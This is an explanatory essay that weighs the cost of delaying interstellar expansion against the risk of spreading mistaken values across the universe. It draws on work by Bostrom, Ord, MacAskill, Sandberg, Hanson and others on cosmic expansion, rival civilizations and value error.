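# Expanding into space now or waiting: the cost of delay against the cost of mistaken values

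## Why the timing of space expansion is a moral question

Space expansion means launching self-sustaining settlements, or probes that copy themselves, beyond the solar system, where they keep spreading from star to star without further decisions from home. Nobody can do it yet. Astronomers took an interest mainly because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life seems likely to arise in many places and yet nobody has seen a trace of it. Philosophers took up the subject later, for different reasons. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that a launch today could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. As far as anyone knows they are empty, and a civilization able to fill them with good lives would seem to have a strong reason not to delay.

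The timing is a moral question because going early and waiting both have drawbacks. The universe is expanding, so every year a few more galaxies move beyond the reach of anything a civilization could send. Meanwhile, stars burn their fuel with nobody there to use the light. But settlers take their moral convictions with them, and people have often been completely confident in terrible ones. A civilization that leaves early may therefore spread a moral mistake over billions of galaxies.

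### How expansion could run on by itself

The usual design is the von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It lands on an asteroid or planet, mines it, builds copies of itself and sends them on. If each probe made only two copies, the thirty-eighth generation alone would outnumber the roughly 250 billion stars of the Milky Way. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) gives ten million years as a low estimate for such probes to cover the whole galaxy, which is about a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

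In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed that a civilization could launch probes at every reachable galaxy from the start, instead of spreading from star to star. A probe coasting through empty space uses no more fuel on a long trip than on a short one. On arrival, each probe would build its own power supply and launch copies at the stars of its new galaxy almost simultaneously. Two or three generations of probes would reach nearly every star.

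"Eternity in Six Hours" also estimates the energy needed. Automated machinery would first take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into solar collectors, with each new collector powering more mining. This would take about 31 years. The collectors would then power the launches. In the most energy-intensive case with a light payload (a self-copying machine of 30 grams), the civilization sends two 15-tonne fusion rockets to each of about 760 million galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light. Those launches take six hours of the sun's output, which gives the paper its title. With a payload of 500 tonnes, the paper's upper bound, they take 11,400 years of the sun's output.

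None of this hardware exists. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce any natural process under their own control and automate any task they can perform. They regard their figures for intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable part of the design. Ten times as much coarse dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way.

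If Armstrong and Sandberg are roughly right, a rich civilization could start expanding with a small share of its resources, so the project would not need everyone's support. They mention religious groups, space enthusiasts and utilitarians who might begin by themselves, and criminal or oppressed groups who might want to get away. A dominant group might even send out probes first, as police, to stop the others from leaving. Whoever starts the expansion, the probes that arrive need no new orders to build and launch more. *Predator-Prey Behaviour* mentions the worry that probes could make errors when copying themselves, and an argument that such risks would persuade intelligent beings to place a moratorium on them. Astronomers have therefore already considered that a civilization might be able to expand and choose not to, though the reason they discuss is the danger of the machines, not doubt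 about their makers' aims.

### The loss from delay, in lives

The best-known case against waiting is *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asked how many people could have lived on the resources that go to waste while nobody uses them. Milan Ćirković had earlier estimated, from the rate at which entropy increases, that at least 10^46 potential lives are lost each century in our own supercluster of galaxies. Bostrom thought this too high for a lower bound, because no known technology could use anywhere near all of that lost entropy. He instead made two estimates based on the number of stars.

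| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Virgo Supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| What one star supports | 10^42 computer operations a second, at 10^17 per mind | 10^10 people |
| Population at any one time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10^29 | over 10^13 |

Bostrom assumes that a life lasts about a century, so a century's delay loses one full population, or 10^38 lives. Dividing that by the little over three billion seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10^28 lives lost per second of delay, which he rounds up to 10^29.

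The first column rests on more assumptions than the second. The 10^42 operations come from Robert Bradbury's design for a computing structure with the mass of a planet around each star, and 10^17 is a rough upper estimate of the processing power of a human brain. The first column also assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences like ours. Readers who doubt this can use the second, biological column, where the only assumption about technology is that an average star could support ten billion people. On that assumption, each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, a small part of what a civilization might reach, partly because the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilization will have got there first.

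Bostrom needs an ethical premise to conclude that it is bad if fewer people ever come to exist. The simplest sufficient premise is the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, whoever has it and whenever it occurs. For example, the total view ranks a world of twenty people with 4 units of wellbeing each (80 in total) above a world of ten people with 5 units each (50 in total), although everyone in the larger world is worse off than anyone in the smaller one. On this view, a happy life that never begins because settlers left late is as much a loss as the same happiness missing from an existing life. Bostrom argues that his conclusion does not require the total view in its pure form. A theory may value friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness, and may even discount the future a little, provided that some large part of what it values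 keeps adding up as more people enjoy it.

### From speed to safety

Bostrom uses expected-value reasoning to conclude that humanity should not hurry, despite the cost of delay. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the philosopher William MacAskill explained the idea with a glass of beer that is 99 percent likely to be delicious and 1 percent likely to contain poison. If the pleasure is scored as 1 and death as −1,000, the expected value of drinking is 0.99 minus 10, or about −9, so one should leave the beer alone, even though drinking it would almost certainly turn out well.

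Expansion has the same structure, with the poison replaced by the chance of never starting. Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Galaxies last for billions of years, while people alive today could delay expansion only by years or decades. He therefore holds that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

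He does not print the arithmetic, but it is short. Let a settled region produce value at a steady rate for a billion years. Leaving ten million years late removes 1 percent of that value. Raising the probability of ever settling it by one percentage point adds 1 percent of that value to the expected total. So the two balance at ten million years if the region lasts one billion, and at more if it lasts longer. The delay also costs nothing in those cases where the civilization would have died out anyway, which pushes the balance point up again. Bostrom's advice to anyone who holds the total view is accordingly to minimize existential risk and to let speed look after itself. (He grants that someone who cares mainly about people already alive has more reason to hurry.)

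The figure of 10^29 is enormous because the possible future is enormous, but a delay of a second, or even a year, loses only a tiny share of that future. *Astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, estimates that a decade's delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe during that decade would lose a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much.

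### An expansion that succeeds and still goes badly

Bostrom summarizes safety as the probability "that colonization will eventually occur". But colonization might occur and be a disaster, or merely a great disappointment, and this is where the cost of mistaken values comes in. He briefly considers the quality of the lives in question. He assumes that they would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption, since a civilization advanced enough to settle the supercluster would probably be able to provide at least minimally favourable conditions. Perhaps it would be able to, but it might not want to, and a life barely worth living may fall far short of the best that the same resources could have supported. His definition of existential risk is wide enough to cover an expansion that wastes most of its potential, but the ten-million-year comparison leaves this risk out because it weighs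 only whether settlement happens against when.

MacAskill worries that this kind of failure is likely. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. Kant was an early proponent of universal democracy who also ranked the races by moral worth and saw no place for women in civil society. If the Athenians of Aristotle's day had had self-copying probes, they could have sent out slave-holding societies in good conscience. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that people today are making comparably serious errors without seeing them.

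His remedy, which he named the long reflection in the same interview, is to delay expanding into space. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then, with far more knowledge and technical power than it has now, it would spend a very long time working out what is of value before trying to build civilization in any one way. He gave the example of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he said is nothing for a species that may last billions of years. In a second interview that year, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill spoke of perhaps a million years and called even that "just very little time indeed".

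Ord took up the proposal in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, he asked for "centuries (or more)", much less than MacAskill's million years. Both place the reflection after humanity has made itself safe and before any irreversible project on a cosmic scale. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that MacAskill helped set up, uses the decision whether to spread to the stars as its example of a step that might warrant such a pause.

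Robert Wiblin, who conducted the first interview, asked whether the plan was to turn entire planets over to academic philosophers. MacAskill admitted that the conclusion might look self-serving coming from a moral philosopher, but he thought it followed for anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously and believes that inquiry can make at least some progress on it. The argument depends heavily on the second condition, because if ten thousand years of debate left people with the convictions they started with, they would have given up some galaxies and gained nothing.

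A civilization's value error is the share of achievable value it loses through mistaken goals or moral beliefs. If its settlements realize only 70 percent of the value they could have, the value error is 30 percent. Waiting is better when it can be expected to reduce this error by more than the delay loses, including the chance that the civilization destroys itself before it leaves. A large value error is therefore not enough reason to wait. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable volume, and remarks that an equally small improvement in what a civilization achieves in each galaxy would make up for it. That seems easy to achieve, but whether a real civilization would do so by waiting depends on how fragile value is and whether moral views tend to improve with time. Both the improvement needed and the expected gain from waiting also change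 for someone who discounts later benefits, gives no weight to creating new people, or suspects that a settled universe could be worse than an empty one. The question is therefore at what size of value error, and under which ethical assumptions, waiting is better.

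## What each year of delay costs

Comparing the loss from waiting with the loss from mistaken values requires a common measure. For waiting, we can use the yearly loss rate, which is the fraction of achievable future value that a civilization forfeits by starting its expansion one year later. Ord's figure of one part in five billion is one such rate. It follows from a few measurements of the universe and simple algebra, but it also rests on assumptions about stars, probes and neighbouring civilizations that could raise or lower it.

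### How the reachable universe shrinks

Space is expanding, carrying distant galaxies away from us and from each other. A galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. The expansion is also speeding up, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unexplained form of energy that fills space. In their standard model, which Ord adopts, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

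This limits travel even at the speed of light. Imagine a grid running through space with the galaxies pinned to it, so that the grid stretches as they move apart. A ray of light covers one light year of actual space each year, but a light year spans less and less of the grid. Measured on the grid, light keeps slowing down, and the total distance it will ever cover is finite. A ray that set out at the Big Bang will end up 62.9 billion light years away, measured at today's scale. It has covered 46.4 billion of them in the 13.8 billion years since, which leaves 16.5 billion. A ray that leaves Earth today can also travel 16.5 billion light years on this scale, and this distance is the radius of the reachable universe. Fewer than 5 percent of the galaxies now observable lie within it.

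Each year uses up about one more light year of that radius. Call the radius R. The volume of a sphere goes as R cubed, so taking one light year off the radius removes a fraction of about 3/R of the volume. With R at 16.5 billion, that is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. In galaxies, it comes to about three a year out of some 20 billion. (Three is an average. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups and clusters, and a whole cluster drops out of reach at once.)

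Slower travel barely changes the fraction of reachable volume lost with each year of delay. A civilization whose probes average a tenth of light speed can reach only a tenth as far, and so a thousandth of the volume. But the radius it can reach shrinks a tenth as fast, so the yearly loss is still 3/R. Ord finds that this holds down to about 2 percent of light speed, below which the uneven distribution of nearby galaxies starts to matter.

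Three galaxies a year is thousands of stars every second, but the relevant figure for the decision is the share lost, as with Bostrom's counts of lives. Ord (2020) makes the same point in *The precipice*, and it holds as long as the benefit of waiting applies to everything the civilization later settles.

### Losses over longer delays

For delays that are short compared with billions of years, the loss is the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years.

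| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 part in 55 million | about 300 |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in 5.5 million | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1 part in 550,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,500 (0.018 percent) | about 3 million |
| 10 million years | 1 part in 550 (0.18 percent) | about 30 million |

MacAskill's ten thousand years of debate would therefore lose about one part in 550,000 of the total. Ord calculates that the loss reaches 1 percent only after 50 million years. Bostrom would have accepted ten million years of delay to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, but on this geometry the same reduction would justify 50 million. A delay of a billion years would lose about a fifth of the total, and ten billion about four fifths. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group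 would remain.

These are losses of value only if value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies settled. On the total view it does, if galaxies can each support about the same amount of wellbeing. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that someone might think knowledge has its full value only when a whole civilization shares it. The expansion of space will eventually cut all contact between distant groups of galaxies, so on this view losing the chance to settle them would matter much less.

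The calculation so far ignores when a probe arrives. Someone who cares about wasted starlight will also want to count how many years each galaxy is used. Suppose that expansion proceeds at light speed and that every galaxy stops being useful T years from now. The total then adds up over time as well as the three dimensions of space, so it grows as the fourth power of T, and a year's delay loses a fraction 4/T of it. If the deadline is 16.5 billion years away, to match R, the loss is 4/R, or one part in 4.1 billion, a third more than when arrival time is ignored. A nearer deadline raises the loss, to one part in 1.25 billion if galaxies stop being useful in 5 billion years, around the time the sun burns out.

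Ord gives reasons to expect a much later deadline. New stars will keep forming for at least a trillion years, and the smallest stars burn for trillions. Starlight is also only a small part of the energy a galaxy could supply. Stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole radiates 5.7 percent. A civilization that could power itself from black holes would therefore lose little from the starlight that escaped before it arrived.

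The computer scientist Paul Christiano reached a similar figure in 2013 without any model of cosmic expansion. Pablo (2023), a contributor to the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, summarizes his argument. The universe has lasted for about 10 billion years, so before looking at any details, one should not expect natural processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value in a year. Had they worked much faster, little would be left by now. The known processes seem consistent with this bound, though Ord's rate is nearly double Christiano's, so the bound holds only to within a small factor. The universe's age is also weaker evidence than it appears, because intelligent observers probably take billions of years to evolve and would see a long past even in a universe that was about to fall apart. But unlike Ord's reasoning, Christiano's would still hold if the standard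 model of cosmology turned out to be wrong.

That model's weak point is its assumption that dark energy keeps the same density forever. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If its density is constant, w is −1, and measurements put w within about 10 percent of that. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the reachable universe is still finite, so Ord's results would change little. If w is above −1/3, a civilization could keep reaching new galaxies without limit, and this reason for haste would largely disappear. If w is below −1, the expansion would run away and eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in what is known as the Big Rip. A civilization would then have good reason to be less patient, and how much less would depend on how soon the Big Rip came.

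### Faster probes and a colder universe

Waiting can also bring gains unrelated to ethics that offset part of the loss, most plainly faster probes. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) compares a probe that leaves now at speed v₁ with a faster one that leaves d years later at speed v₂. Over a distance L, the later probe arrives first if L/v₁ is greater than d + L/v₂. For a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, a speed increase of about one part in a billion justifies a year's wait. Raising the speed from 80 to 80.1 percent of light speed would shorten a journey of the same length by about 1.5 million years, so it would justify waiting up to that long. The same improvement also extends the civilization's reach by one part in 800, and only a delay of some 20 million years would cancel that gain.

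How a probe travels matters still more. A coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes because space is expanding. Sandberg reports a calculation by Armstrong in which a probe launched at half the speed of light reaches about 4 billion light years if it coasts all the way, and 7.5 billion if it stops once every billion years to accelerate again. Stopping to accelerate makes the reachable volume more than six times larger, a difference at least as great as what a civilization would lose by waiting ten billion years.

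These gains are limited, however, because nothing can travel faster than light and a fast probe needs a great deal of fuel to stop. Even with a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into light, a probe would need a mass of 3.7 times its payload to brake from 87 percent of light speed, and about 20 times to brake from 99.5 percent. Once engines are close to the best that physics allows, there is no further reason to wait for faster probes. Sandberg finds that a group does well to settle nearby space first, at lower speeds, and then use the resources it gains there to launch fast probes at distant targets. The prospect of faster probes is therefore a reason to delay only the distant launches.

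The physics of computing provides another argument for waiting. Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit, which is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. Radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps empty space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and that temperature is falling. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will reach a floor of a few times 10^−30 degrees in about 1.4 trillion years. A given amount of energy would then allow about 10^30 times as many erasures as it does today. They conclude that a civilization whose aims depend on computation, such as one made up of simulated minds, should store its energy and stay dormant until then. They call this aestivation, the summer counterpart of hibernation,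 and offer it as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens.

On this hypothesis, a civilization expands first and then goes dormant, because it wants to store as much matter as possible. Delaying the launch would still lose galaxies at the rate of 3/R. But if nobody will use a galaxy for a trillion years, reaching it a million years late loses only the fuel its stars burn during the delay, so the extra loss from late arrival is nearly zero.

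Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the idea that a civilization can compute more by sleeping until the universe is colder. They argue that computers use up negentropy, the amount of additional disorder that matter can absorb before it reaches equilibrium. A hot star beside a cold cloud of gas has a lot of negentropy. An engine that runs on the temperature difference can erase bits and move the resulting disorder into the gas, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error however warm the sky is. The sky's temperature matters only if a civilization has to release its disorder there, which it doesn't have to do until it controls all the matter within reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature.

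From then on, waiting would be better. In Bennett and colleagues' simple model, a civilization that waits for the sky to finish cooling erases far more bits than one that uses each small temperature difference as it appears. Sandberg and colleagues' reasoning therefore works for a universe that is already exhausted, and ours is a long way from that. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation might overturn both sides' results. They also see the cooling as a reason to expand, because a civilization could build a container from inert material, trap some of the background radiation inside, and use it as another place to put disorder. Even burnt-out matter would therefore be worth collecting. The two groups disagree about when a civilization should use its matter, but neither gives it a reason to delay collecting it.

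### Rival civilizations

If other civilizations are also expanding, a late starter may lose galaxies to them long before the expansion of space puts any out of reach. Suppose these civilizations arise an average distance D apart, expand at a fraction f of light speed, and keep whatever they reach first. Two neighbours that start together meet halfway, at D/2 from each home. If one starts a year late, the meeting point moves f/2 light years towards it. The radius of its territory is then smaller by a fraction f/D, and the volume by about 3f/D. With D at one billion light years and f close to 1, the loss is about one part in 300 million a year, some 16 times the rate in a universe with no other civilizations. For the loss to reach one part in a million a year, the civilizations would have to be only 3 million light years apart, roughly the distance to the nearest large galaxy.

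Nobody has seen such a civilization, so any estimate of D is indirect. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. Some stars last about two thousand times as long as the sun, so most of the time in which life could evolve may lie ahead. Advanced life may also require several very improbable evolutionary steps. If so, the chance that it has evolved by a given date rises as a high power of the time elapsed (the paper's middle estimate is the sixth power), and most advanced life should appear much later than we did.

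Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by a deadline. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it holds, and gives that space up only to another grabby civilization. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, no new species can see an empty sky, so any species that sees one must have arisen early. To estimate how often grabby civilizations arise, Hanson and colleagues assume that our own date is typical of when they appear. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that astronomers see no grabby civilizations. Slowly growing regions would by now look enormous in our sky. Regions that grow at more than half the speed of light follow so closely behind their own light that few observers see them coming.

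Hanson and colleagues conclude that each grabby civilization will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They put the density of galaxies at about 70 million per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light years). Dividing the number of galaxies per civilization by this density gives the volume per civilization, and the cube root of that volume gives D.

| Galaxies per civilization | Average distance D | Yearly loss, expanding at near light speed |
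|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 370 million light years | 1 part in 120 million |
| 1 million | 790 million light years | 1 part in 260 million |
| 30 million | 2.5 billion light years | 1 part in 820 million |

Hanson and colleagues estimate that our descendants would meet a neighbour in 200 million to 2 billion years, which provides a check. The formula 3f/D equals 3 divided by twice the time until the meeting, so each year of delay would lose between one part in 130 million and one in 1.3 billion. On the middle row of the table, waiting 10,000 years would lose about one part in 26,000, and waiting a million years about 0.4 percent. Even an unlucky civilization would have some time. In the more crowded of the two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues work out in detail, 1 percent of civilizations meet a neighbour within 6 million years. If all of a civilization's neighbours were that close, it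 would lose one part in 4 million a year.

Jay Olson, whose earlier model Hanson and colleagues adapted, describes a much emptier universe. His *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) includes a case in which 0.00015 civilizations appear per cubic billion light years every billion years and expand at half the speed of light. If that rate had held for the whole age of the universe, D would be about 8 billion light years, and rivals would take about one part in 5 billion a year, the same fraction that is lost to the stretching of space. The most likely reason for the difference is the steep power law in the grabby model, which makes civilizations appear closer together in time and leaves each with less room.

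The grabby estimate therefore depends heavily on the claim that humans are early. If planets around small stars are barren and evolution had only one or two improbable steps to take, we are not especially early, and we lose the main reason to expect close neighbours. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection works only if small stars are ruled out almost completely, not if they are just somewhat less hospitable. They also describe their model as "plausibly over-simplified". The figure of one part in 260 million is better read as the loss from delay if the universe is crowded than as a forecast.

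Rivals could also come from within the same species. Sandberg considers two groups racing for the same galaxies. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group sends faster probes and takes everything, so the poorer group has a motive to launch early and in secret. A single group could lose its entire share through a short delay, so a loss rate of one in billions applies only to a civilization that can wait as a whole.

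### Whether a galaxy taken by rivals is lost

The formula 3f/D counts every galaxy that a rival takes as a total loss, which assumes that the rival keeps it. Sandberg thinks it would, because defenders could destroy a galaxy's resources before an invader got hold of them, so the invader would lose more than it gained. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether neighbours would fight or settle on peaceful borders.

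It also assumes that the rival produces nothing of value with the galaxy. Let q be the value the rival produces there, as a share of what the late civilization would have produced had it launched on time. The loss is then (1 − q) × 3f/D. If q is one half, the middle row of the table becomes one part in 520 million. If q is 1, delay loses nothing, because in a universe full of grabby civilizations every galaxy is eventually settled and delay changes only who settles it. The same correction applies to galaxies that pass beyond the horizon, since civilizations on the far side may still be able to reach them. Those galaxies stay unsettled only if the universe is otherwise empty.

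The size of q depends partly on ethics. The total view counts an alien's happiness the same as a human's, so it gives no reason to prefer settlers just because they are human. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization unsure of its ultimate values might hedge by leaving room for others, including aliens with "different but valid ultimate goals". Hanson and colleagues, however, expect natural selection to favour whatever behaviour promotes expansion, regardless of motive. The civilizations that take the most space would then be good at spreading, but not necessarily at anything else. If they filled their galaxies with suffering, q would be negative and 3f/D would understate the loss.

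A civilization's doubts about its own values also bear on q. If it waits because it fears its present values are badly wrong, it has little reason to assume its neighbours' values are worse, and it should count the galaxies they take as only a partial loss. If it is sure it would do far better with a galaxy than its neighbours would, it has a stronger reason to hurry and had less reason to wait in the first place.

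## How much value mistaken values could lose

A year's delay loses about one part in 5.5 billion of what a civilization could achieve, or perhaps one part in 260 million in a crowded universe. Comparing that loss with the civilization's value error, the share it loses through mistaken goals or moral beliefs, requires a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) provide one in *No Easy Eutopia*. They assign 0 to humanity's near-term extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They define the values in between using gambles, so a future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of near-term extinction. They call a future worth at least 0.9 near-best, or a eutopia, and one worth at least 0.5 mostly great.

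On this scale, a value error of 100 percent is as bad as extinction, but it has a different cause and so needs a different remedy. Greater safety would help a civilization that fears extinction, and better engines would help one that cannot leave its solar system, but neither would help a safe, well-equipped civilization with the wrong aims.

### Three test cases

Suppose the slave-holding Athenians with their probes fill the reachable universe with a society in which two thirds of people are free and live 90 percent as well as anyone could on the same resources, while the other third are slaves whose lives are worth nothing to them. The society achieves 60 percent of what it could have, so its value error is 40 percent, even though it has survived and settled every galaxy it could reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such institutions came from the moral beliefs of the time, not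 from a shortage of resources. If the slaves' lives are worse than nothing, the error is larger, and it can exceed 100 percent if their misery outweighs everyone else's happiness.

A less obvious case is a pleasant future whose citizens deny moral status to most of its minds. Digital minds, computer programs with experiences, could vastly outnumber biological ones, and people might own them and use them as they now use software. Suppose 99 percent of all minds are digital, and each has a life only a fifth as good as it could have been. Even if the citizens, who are the other 1 percent, all have perfect lives, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 21 percent of the achievable value, so the value error is about 79 percent. A survey of the citizens would not reveal this loss, which could occur even if no digital mind suffered.

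The case also shows that defining value error as "mistaken goals or moral beliefs" is slightly too narrow. The citizens may falsely believe that the programs feel nothing, which is a mistake of fact, or they may know the truth and not care. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, compares someone who supports genocide because of a false moral belief with someone who supports it because of a false conspiracy theory, and finds them about equally guilty. Value error should therefore include indifference and factual mistakes about who can be harmed. Conversely, if the programs feel nothing, a civilization that set aside most of its galaxies for them would waste those galaxies.

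Suppose a hundred billion people live wonderfully well around one star and their civilization never leaves. The reachable universe contains about 10^22 stars, so if value grows in proportion to the stars in use, they have achieved one part in 10^22 of what they could. The loss is a failure to expand if they stayed because their engines did not work, and a value error if they stayed because they mistakenly saw nothing good in creating more happy people. But one good solar system may already provide most of what matters, in which case they have lost almost nothing. The definition does not settle how much they lost, because the achievable total depends on the ethical theory used to measure it. Much of the dispute about value error is therefore about that theory.

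### Why a serious mistake is likely

Williams calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe when it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), it is large in scale, and many members of a society share responsibility for it. He gives two reasons to think that liberal Western societies are committing one without knowing it.

One argument that our values may be mistaken comes from history. Almost every society has oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, started needless wars and tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible thought themselves just. The Romans were rightly proud of abolishing human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people, and did not see how much moral progress remained to be made. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. He thinks it naive to suppose that his own generation is the first to get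 everything right, since the first that does will probably have parents who got nearly everything right.

His other argument is that even a society that has corrected every wrong it knows of could still be mistaken about who has moral standing, which promises bind, how much punishment is just, or what the rich owe the poor. If we are 95 percent confident on each of fifteen independent questions that our practice is not catastrophic, the chance that we are right about all fifteen is 0.95^15, or 46 percent. Williams thinks the true chance is lower, because a real list would be longer and because some errors exclude each other (a court system cannot be both too harsh and too lenient overall), which makes it more likely that one of them is present. But if the same habits of moral thinking lie behind all fifteen answers, a society that gets one right will tend to get the others right, and the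 chance of being right about all of them could be as high as 95 percent.

Williams discusses whether a catastrophe is happening but says little about the share of value it destroys. He has in mind harm on the order of a million victims a year, which is a third of one percent of the population in a country of 300 million. A civilization with one such flaw might have a value error of 1 percent or less.

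In the footnotes to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that, unlike Williams, they use "moral catastrophe" to mean a large loss of value, whoever is responsible. Their main example is animal farming, in which tens of billions of animals a year live in misery. They think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. They add that on most moral outlooks, the present world contains some catastrophe. People with pro-life views would point to over 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality and alienated work. These outlooks contradict each other, so they cannot all be right, but nearly all of them imply that a rich and technically capable society can lose much of its potential value without most of its members noticing.

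### A utopia with something missing

Perhaps the worst of these wrongs would disappear as people became richer and better informed. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which this has happened. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. Anyone who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose will think this future is at least mostly great.

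Moorhouse and MacAskill then look for ways such a future could still lose most of its value. The most obvious is that its population could be too small. A larger population would not make the existing people better off, so few of them would ask for one, yet a galaxy full of such lives might be worth billions of times as much as one solar system of them. People also disagree about the best use of a given amount of resources. On the total view, it might be to create immense numbers of moderately happy beings. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, so the same population could count as a loss.

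They find a similar problem in the nature of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only the quality of experience matters, while others also value knowledge, friendship and beauty for their own sake. Today the two groups recommend much the same policies, because curing or educating people usually serves both aims. A civilization that can design minds could pursue one aim without the other. It might build "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. If hedonism is true, such machines are close to ideal and a galaxy of artists and scientists wastes its resources, but if it is false, the machines may be almost worthless.

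If galaxies go to whoever arrives first, a few people may end up controlling nearly everything. If everyone alive receives an equal share, much of the universe may go to people who squander it or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists would say that most of the cosmos should remain a nature reserve, but on the total view this would waste nearly all its potential value. A society could also ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, or fill its worlds with near-identical lives when variety matters. It could even be so anxious to avoid moral error that it stifles freedom and openness.

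Common-sense utopia is defined as free of war, oppression and most suffering, so its remaining flaws are mostly goods that its people failed to create. On the total view, failing to create something good can lose as much value as an act of cruelty. Many people would deny this, and their objection is stronger against these examples than against the examples from history.

### Whether flaws add or multiply

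Moorhouse and MacAskill propose that the value of a future may work like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety and size. If each factor is scored from 0 to 1, a civilization that scores 0.8 on each of five factors gets 0.8^5, or 33 percent, of the possible value. With ten factors it gets 11 percent, so it could do fairly well on every factor and still lose 89 percent of the value.

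| Score on every factor | Value left with 5 factors | With 10 factors | With 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent | 1 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 percent | 35 percent | 12 percent |
| 95 percent | 77 percent | 60 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent |

If the factors were averaged instead of multiplied, each row would keep its original score however many factors there were. The difference is larger when one score is very low. Forethought's example has six factors, scored at 94, 98, 3, 89, 99 and 87 percent. Their average is 78 percent, a value error of 22 percent, while their product is 2.1 percent, a value error of 98 percent.

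Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a model in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth 0.03, and three quarters are worth less than 0.034. The best feasible future, which for this example they place at the 99.9th percentile, is worth 0.48. A mostly great future must be worth at least half that, and only about 1.6 percent of futures in the model are.

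The result depends on the five factors being independent. If they always shared a single random score, the average future would be worth one sixth instead of one thirty-second, although no factor had improved on average. Moorhouse makes this point in general terms in the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), the summary that he and MacAskill posted on the EA Forum. The point is relevant to waiting because a civilization that learned to reason better might improve on many questions at once.

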